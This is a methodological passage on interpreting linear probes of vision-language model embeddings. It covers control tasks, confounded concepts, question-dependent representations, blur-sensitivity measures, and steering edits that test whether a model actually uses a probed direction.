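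An experimenter could narrow this down by saving the embedding of the question's last word after each of the eight cross-attention layers and again at the end of the language model, then training a probe at each point. If the probes fail at every point, that would suggest that the cross-attention layers did not pass on the concept. If a probe succeeds after one of these layers but the probe at the end fails, that would indicate that the concept was lost inside the language model. If the probe at the end succeeds but the model answers wrongly, the problem is in the output. These probes would need the same pictures and yes/no labels as a probe on the encoder, because the published separators were trained on outlined patches and a single word's embedding has no patches to outline.

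## What a gap between probe and answer proves

In the driving-simulator study by Theodoridis and colleagues, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 identified the lit blinker 99.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right half the time. These percentages alone don't establish that the model identifies the lit blinker and uses that information internally but fails to report it. The probe may have learned part of the task itself instead of reading the result from the embedding. Its direction may represent something that usually accompanies the concept. Even if the direction represents the concept, the rest of the model may never use it.

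### Two hundred images, one by one

Take an invented test of 200 images, half of which contain the concept:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Probe wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

On the 200 images, the probe is 85% accurate and the answers are 65% accurate, a gap of 20 points. These accuracies don't determine how often only one of the two is right. The probe alone could be right on anywhere from 40 to 70 images, and the answer alone on anywhere from 0 to 30. A report therefore needs to include both percentages and the number of images on which both are right, only the probe is right, only the answer is right, and neither is right.

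The 50 images in the top row overstate how often the embedding held the information and the answer was still wrong, because some of them are lucky guesses by the probe. Suppose the probe reads the concept correctly on *k* images and guesses on the rest. Then

*k* + (200 − *k*) / 2 = 170

so *k* is 140. The probe guesses on 60 images and is lucky on 30. A guess is as likely to be right as wrong whatever the model answers, so the 30 lucky images should have about the same mix of answers as the 30 unlucky ones in the bottom row, which is 10 right and 20 wrong. About 20 of the 50 images are therefore luck. The remaining 30, or 15% of the test, are the ones that could support the claim about unused information.

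The table doesn't show which images those 30 are. Retraining the probe on different samples of the training data would help identify them, since lucky guesses should change from one probe to the next. However, a probe that relies on a misleading cue makes the same predictions every time, and this calculation counts those predictions as readings of the concept.

On the 10 images where only the model's answer is right, the model may have used information that the probe misses, perhaps because it is encoded nonlinearly. This is weak evidence, because coin flips would have been right on about 15 of the 30 images that the probe got wrong. If the model had been right on 25 of those 30, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the probe would clearly be missing information.

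### What a probe can learn by itself

A large network trained on raw pixels can learn to detect dogs, so in a loose sense the pixels contain the concept, as does any embedding that preserves the image. The claim that an embedding holds a concept is therefore informative only if the probe is too simple to do the recognition itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector, and trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy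 on the control task:

| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network memorizes random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

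The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. Comparing probe accuracy across the layers of a vision-language model could mislead in the same way if the experimenter doesn't run a control at each layer.

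To reproduce this test with photographs, the experimenter needs to assign random labels to something that recurs in both the training and test sets. The word "dog" occurs in both sets of sentences, so memorizing its tag helps in the test. Each photograph occurs only once, so if each gets a random label, any probe scores about 50% on new photographs, however large it is, and the score doesn't measure memorization. The experimenter can instead give the same random label to all the pictures from one camera in a set of street photographs.

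A variant of the control addresses a more likely problem, that the probe recognizes the camera and not the pedestrian. Suppose one camera shows a pedestrian in 90% of its pictures and another in only 10%. A probe that recognizes only the camera scores 90%. Shuffling the real labels among each camera's pictures preserves that camera's share of pedestrians, so this probe still scores 90%. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels therefore gains only five points from information about individual pictures. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to two language models, with positions in the text in place of cameras. All 50 of its main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

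*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, which makes memorization the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe, and a low value may only mean that individual words are hard to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. A probe that needs a complicated rule uses more bits, so the experimenter doesn't have to tune the probe's size.

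The model with random weights is also a baseline. An untrained encoder still mixes pixel values into its patch vectors, so a probe for "red" or "sky" may do well on it. If a probe scores 80% on the untrained encoder and 85% on the trained one, training has done little to make the concept readable. That weakens a claim about what the model has learned. But the information is still in the embedding, and the model may fail to use it when it answers.

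### A direction for cats or for sofas

If the control uses purely random labels, high selectivity is not enough to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models from their internal values, treats high selectivity as such an indication. Suppose that 90 of 100 test pictures with a cat also show a sofa, as do 10 of 100 without a cat. A direction that represents only sofas then detects cats with 90% accuracy. Its selectivity is also high because it doesn't help in memorizing random labels.

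Goldberg and colleagues used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to a score. For one COCO photograph, the map for Llama's "person" vector gave high weight to large areas with no person in them, including some jars and pans. When they replaced this general vector with the average embedding of the picture's own highest-scoring patches, the SuperActivators, the new map concentrated on the person. With Llama's separators on COCO, this replacement matched or improved the overlap with the annotators' outlines for all nine attribution methods. The highest-scoring patches may therefore be less affected by correlated objects than the general vector is. However, the comparison used only pictures that contained the concept, so it didn't test for false alarms.

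Changing the backgrounds can show whether a probe detects cats or sofas. The experimenter cuts out the cats along their outlines and pastes half of them onto sofas and half onto lawns, then does the same with other animals so that the seams don't reveal which images contain cats. If the probe responds only to sofas, its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Removing the cat and leaving the sofa shows whether the setting alone triggers the probe.

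The blinker result holds up well here, because the simulated images differed only in the property under test. Most photographs offer no such guarantee.

### When the probe fails

A probe can fail to detect a concept even when the embedding encodes it. For example, suppose an embedding has one entry for each of two objects, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. The objects have the same colour exactly when the product of their entries is +1. But a linear probe can classify at most three of the four colour combinations correctly, so its accuracy is at most 75% on data balanced across the combinations.

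Probes also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few training images, averaging over too many patches or the wrong choice of layer. A probe with a hidden layer can test whether the concept is encoded non-linearly, but it again raises the problem that the probe may learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the embeddings. The experimenter can try probes of increasing size and run the control for each. If the concept is detected only when the control accuracy also rises, the test doesn't settle whether the embeddings encode it.

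### The question can change the image

Even a probe that passes every check may read a different state from the one that produced the answer. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. In both models, the image tokens pass through the language model's layers, so a question placed before the image can change those tokens' representations.

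Their pictures each contained three coloured shapes, with no colour or shape repeated. Each question referred to certain objects, called its referents. For "Is there a circle shape in the image?", the referent is the circle, if there is one. Other questions asked for the number of red shapes or for the shape above a green square. The researchers trained linear probes on the image tokens of single objects to distinguish referents from other objects. When the question came before the image, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL rose from about 50% in the early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers. When the question was replaced with an empty text, a caption of the picture, or a caption that named only absent objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

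We should expect chance accuracy in those three cases, since nothing in a picture determines what someone will ask about it. This result rules out a visible difference between referents and other objects. The main finding is that accuracy rises when the question comes first. In that case, the language model had marked the relevant object in the image tokens.

The question also changed the scores for ordinary concepts. Song and colleagues computed a vector for each colour and shape from pictures without any text. When they put "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" before the picture, the objects' scores along their shape vectors rose, while the colour scores changed much less. A request to focus on colour had the opposite effect. So the activation score for "red" depends on the text as well as the picture, and a threshold chosen without a question may be wrong when one is added.

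If the image comes before the question, the image tokens in these models contain no information from the question. A probe on those tokens therefore reads a state from before the question, while the answer comes from later tokens that have combined the image and the question. The same is true of a probe on Llama 3.2 Vision's patch embeddings. We can claim that a probe reads what the answer was based on only if it uses the same prompt and the token from which the reply begins, as the last-layer probes for the blinkers did.

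### Sorting errors with more questions

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted errors by asking follow-up questions. They tested four models, including the Llama 3.2 model from the SuperActivator study. They used 4,863 factual questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals, such as where an insect in a photograph is native to. They had already removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image.

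For each picture, the researchers first checked whether the model recognized the subject. It had to answer "Yes" when asked about the correct name and "No" for three wrong names of the same kind. If it passed but got the factual question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. A right answer at that point meant that the model had the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. A wrong one meant that the fact itself was probably missing. The ranges are across the four models:

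| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognized | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Fact recalled only with the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Fact missing even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most of the remaining questions had correct answers. A missing fact was usually the most common problem, and improving the encoder would not fix that. The middle row is closest to the idea of information the model holds but doesn't use.

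Vo and colleagues also tested whether probes could predict the outcome before the model began its reply. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random detector scores roughly the share of positives. The table gives averages over the four models, multiplied by 100:

| Decision | Best embeddings | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject recognized or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
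| Subject unknown, or picture too degraded | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Answer right or wrong, subject recognized | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Fact missing, or not recalled | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes for recognition and for right answers each cover a little under half of the distance from their random scores to 100, although the recognition probe's score is much higher. The probe for separating missing facts from unrecalled ones barely beats guessing. The 97.0 probably overstates how well a probe can tell pictures that are too degraded from pictures of unknown subjects. The researchers made the degraded pictures by adding blur, noise and compression to pictures that the model had recognized, while the pictures of unknown subjects were clean, so a probe could score well by detecting the damage.

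The larger limit is that the recognition check is itself a prompted detector. If a model answers "No" to the right name, the researchers count the subject as unknown, although a probe might find it in the embedding, so the check can't distinguish a failure to represent the subject from a failure to report it. Guessing is a smaller problem, since a model that answered yes or no at random to each of the four questions would pass only one time in sixteen. Vo and colleagues describe the categories as practical diagnoses rather than the true causes of the errors.

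They then used the predicted category to choose a remedy, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5 carried out most of the remedies by repairing images, describing the subjects or supplying relevant facts, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5's own knowledge. The result shows that the combined system works better than the original model, but it is weak evidence that the predicted causes were right.

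### Blurring the part that matters

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, instead changed the picture and measured whether the output moved. Software found the object that a question was about and blurred it. If *p* is the model's probability for each possible next token with the clean picture and *q* the probability with the blurred one, the sensitivity is

VSI = Σ *p*(*i*) ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

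The VSI is zero if the answer probabilities don't change. If the only options are "Yes" and "No", a fall in P(yes) from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a VSI of about 0.05, and Zhang counted samples with a VSI below that as insensitive. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive. In a test with one model, blurring the whole picture reduced the insensitive share to 6%, so the model did use the image in general.

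The study then compared probes with answers on 83 images that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe on each model's vision encoder told blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first, gets gaps of 0.66 to 0.71 across the models, and concludes that the encoder has the evidence but that it doesn't reach the output.

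That subtraction exaggerates the gap. A probe scores 50% by guessing, while a model that ignores the picture changes its answer 0% of the time. Correcting the probe for chance reduces the difference to between 0.38 and 0.47. The choice of images also favours a large gap, because these 83 were chosen because Qwen3-VL's output barely moved on them. The other models tend to be insensitive to the same samples, but the rankings correlate moderately, at 0.40 on average, so the other models' results are more informative than Qwen3-VL's.

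A more basic problem is that the probe detects blur, while the question is whether an object is present. If a blurred spoon is still recognizable, "Yes" is the right answer to both pictures. The problem is worse for questions about absent objects, which make up half of POPE, one of the three benchmarks. The software was supposed to blur the whole image when it couldn't find the object, but on POPE it did so less than 3% of the time. If the sample kept POPE's balance, the software must usually have blurred some other object when the one in question was absent, which should not change a correct "No".

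Some insensitive outputs may not have been answers at all. With the study's settings, Qwen3-VL-8B produced repetitive nonsense for 141 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 333. Zhang left these out of the accuracy figures but kept them in the sensitivity measurements. Most of the insensitive answers that could be scored were right. In the least sensitive fifth of Qwen3-VL's POPE answers, 10.5% were wrong, compared with none in the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, MMVP, the least sensitive answers were wrong less often than the most sensitive ones (15% compared with 25%). Low sensitivity can be a warning sign, but it doesn't identify a perceptual or cognitive failure in any particular image.

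### From reading a direction to changing it

Whether a model uses a direction is a question about cause, and a probe's accuracy can't settle it. Suppose the final embedding has one entry that is +1 with a cat and −1 without, and another that is +1 with a sofa and −1 without. In a test where half of the cats and half of the other animals are on sofas, a probe on the "cat" entry scores 100%. Two different models could then give answers that are right only half the time:

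| | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | For a cat on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 × sofa | −2, so "No" |
| Model B | cat + 2 × sofa | −1, so "No" |

Model A doesn't use the "cat" entry. Model B does, but the sofa outweighs it. The two models have identical probe scores and answers, so only an edit can distinguish them. If the experimenter changes the "cat" entry from +1 to −1, the difference between the logits stays at −2 in Model A and drops from −1 to −3 in Model B. Both models still answer "No" after the edit, so the experimenter has to measure the logits and not just the answers.

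If we ignore the final normalization, moving the final embedding by *a* along a probe's direction *w* changes the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit by *a*(*u* · *w*), where *u* is the output vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". A probe can be perfect even when *u* · *w* is zero. This simple formula doesn't hold for edits at earlier layers, because the layers that follow can transform the edit.

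Goldberg and colleagues made a different kind of edit, to the attention heads that, according to their theory, produce the tail of high scores. On COCO and GoEmotions, they removed heads one at a time, starting with those most aligned with the concept, and compared the effect with that of 64 random orders. They measured the difference between the average score of the top 5% of tokens and that of tokens in the middle of the range. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, the aligned order reduced this difference more than the random orders did. The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP. In Llama, the aligned order reduced the difference more for all three concepts.

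This is evidence that the heads help produce the tail, but the result is partly expected, because the researchers chose heads whose weights write along the concept's direction and then measured scores along that direction. They measured right after the attention step, so we don't know whether the effect lasts to the end of the model. They also didn't measure answers, so we can't tell from the ablations whether Llama's replies depend on the tail.

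Song and colleagues did measure answers. They averaged the difference between an object's embeddings when it was the referent and when it wasn't, and used the result as a steering vector, a vector added to or subtracted from a model's embeddings to change its behaviour. When a picture contained a circle, they subtracted the vector from the circle's image tokens to try to turn a "Yes" into a "No". When there was no circle, they added it to another shape's tokens to try to get a "Yes". In Qwen2.5-VL, the edits changed nearly all the yes/no and position answers and about 60% of the counts. Vectors made from simple shapes also worked on a set of 100 COCO photographs.

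Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse, but at high enough strengths they too could turn "Yes" into "No" or a count of one into zero, probably because they damaged the object's representation. Song and colleagues therefore limited all their vectors to strengths at which random ones didn't yet work. Getting the model to report a circle that isn't there is better evidence than getting it to miss one, since damage alone is less likely to cause a false report.

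The steering vector marks an object as relevant to the question rather than representing "circle". Adding it to a square makes the model answer as if there were a circle, although the edit contains no information about shape. If the model fails to mark a circle as relevant, it may therefore answer "No" even though a probe for "circle" succeeds on the same image tokens. This is only a possible explanation for the gap, because the study didn't run that probe.

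In another test, Song and colleagues froze the referent's image tokens from a certain layer onward, so that later layers couldn't update them. This weakened the model's preference for the right colour or shape over the other object's, even when they froze the tokens only for the last few layers. In Yoshida and colleagues' diagram study, by contrast, replacing the important patches just before the end did not change the number of correct answers. The two results are compatible, because a preference can weaken without changing the answer, and the studies also used different models and prompts.

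Theodoridis and colleagues came closest to testing concept directions themselves. They moved embeddings along their probes' directions and made pedestrians and barrels disappear from the models' descriptions. Together with the steering of yes/no answers, this is good evidence that information in a linear direction can control what a model outputs. However, both experiments started from cases that the models already handled correctly. Song and colleagues edited only examples that the model had answered correctly, and made those answers wrong.

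The gap is about the opposite case, which in the invented test means the 50 images on which only the probe was right. A direct test would strengthen whatever the probe reads there, without using the labels. For a probe with no offset, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* + *k* (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*

which increases the part of the embedding *h* that lies along *w* by a factor of 1 + *k* and leaves the rest alone. It should be small enough to keep the embedding within its natural range. If the edit corrects many of the 50 answers, the model can respond to the direction, but the signal was too weak or something else outweighed it. If the logits don't move at all, the probe is reading something that the answer doesn't depend on. The experimenter should apply the same edit to the 30 images on which the probe was wrong, where it ought to push the answers the wrong way.
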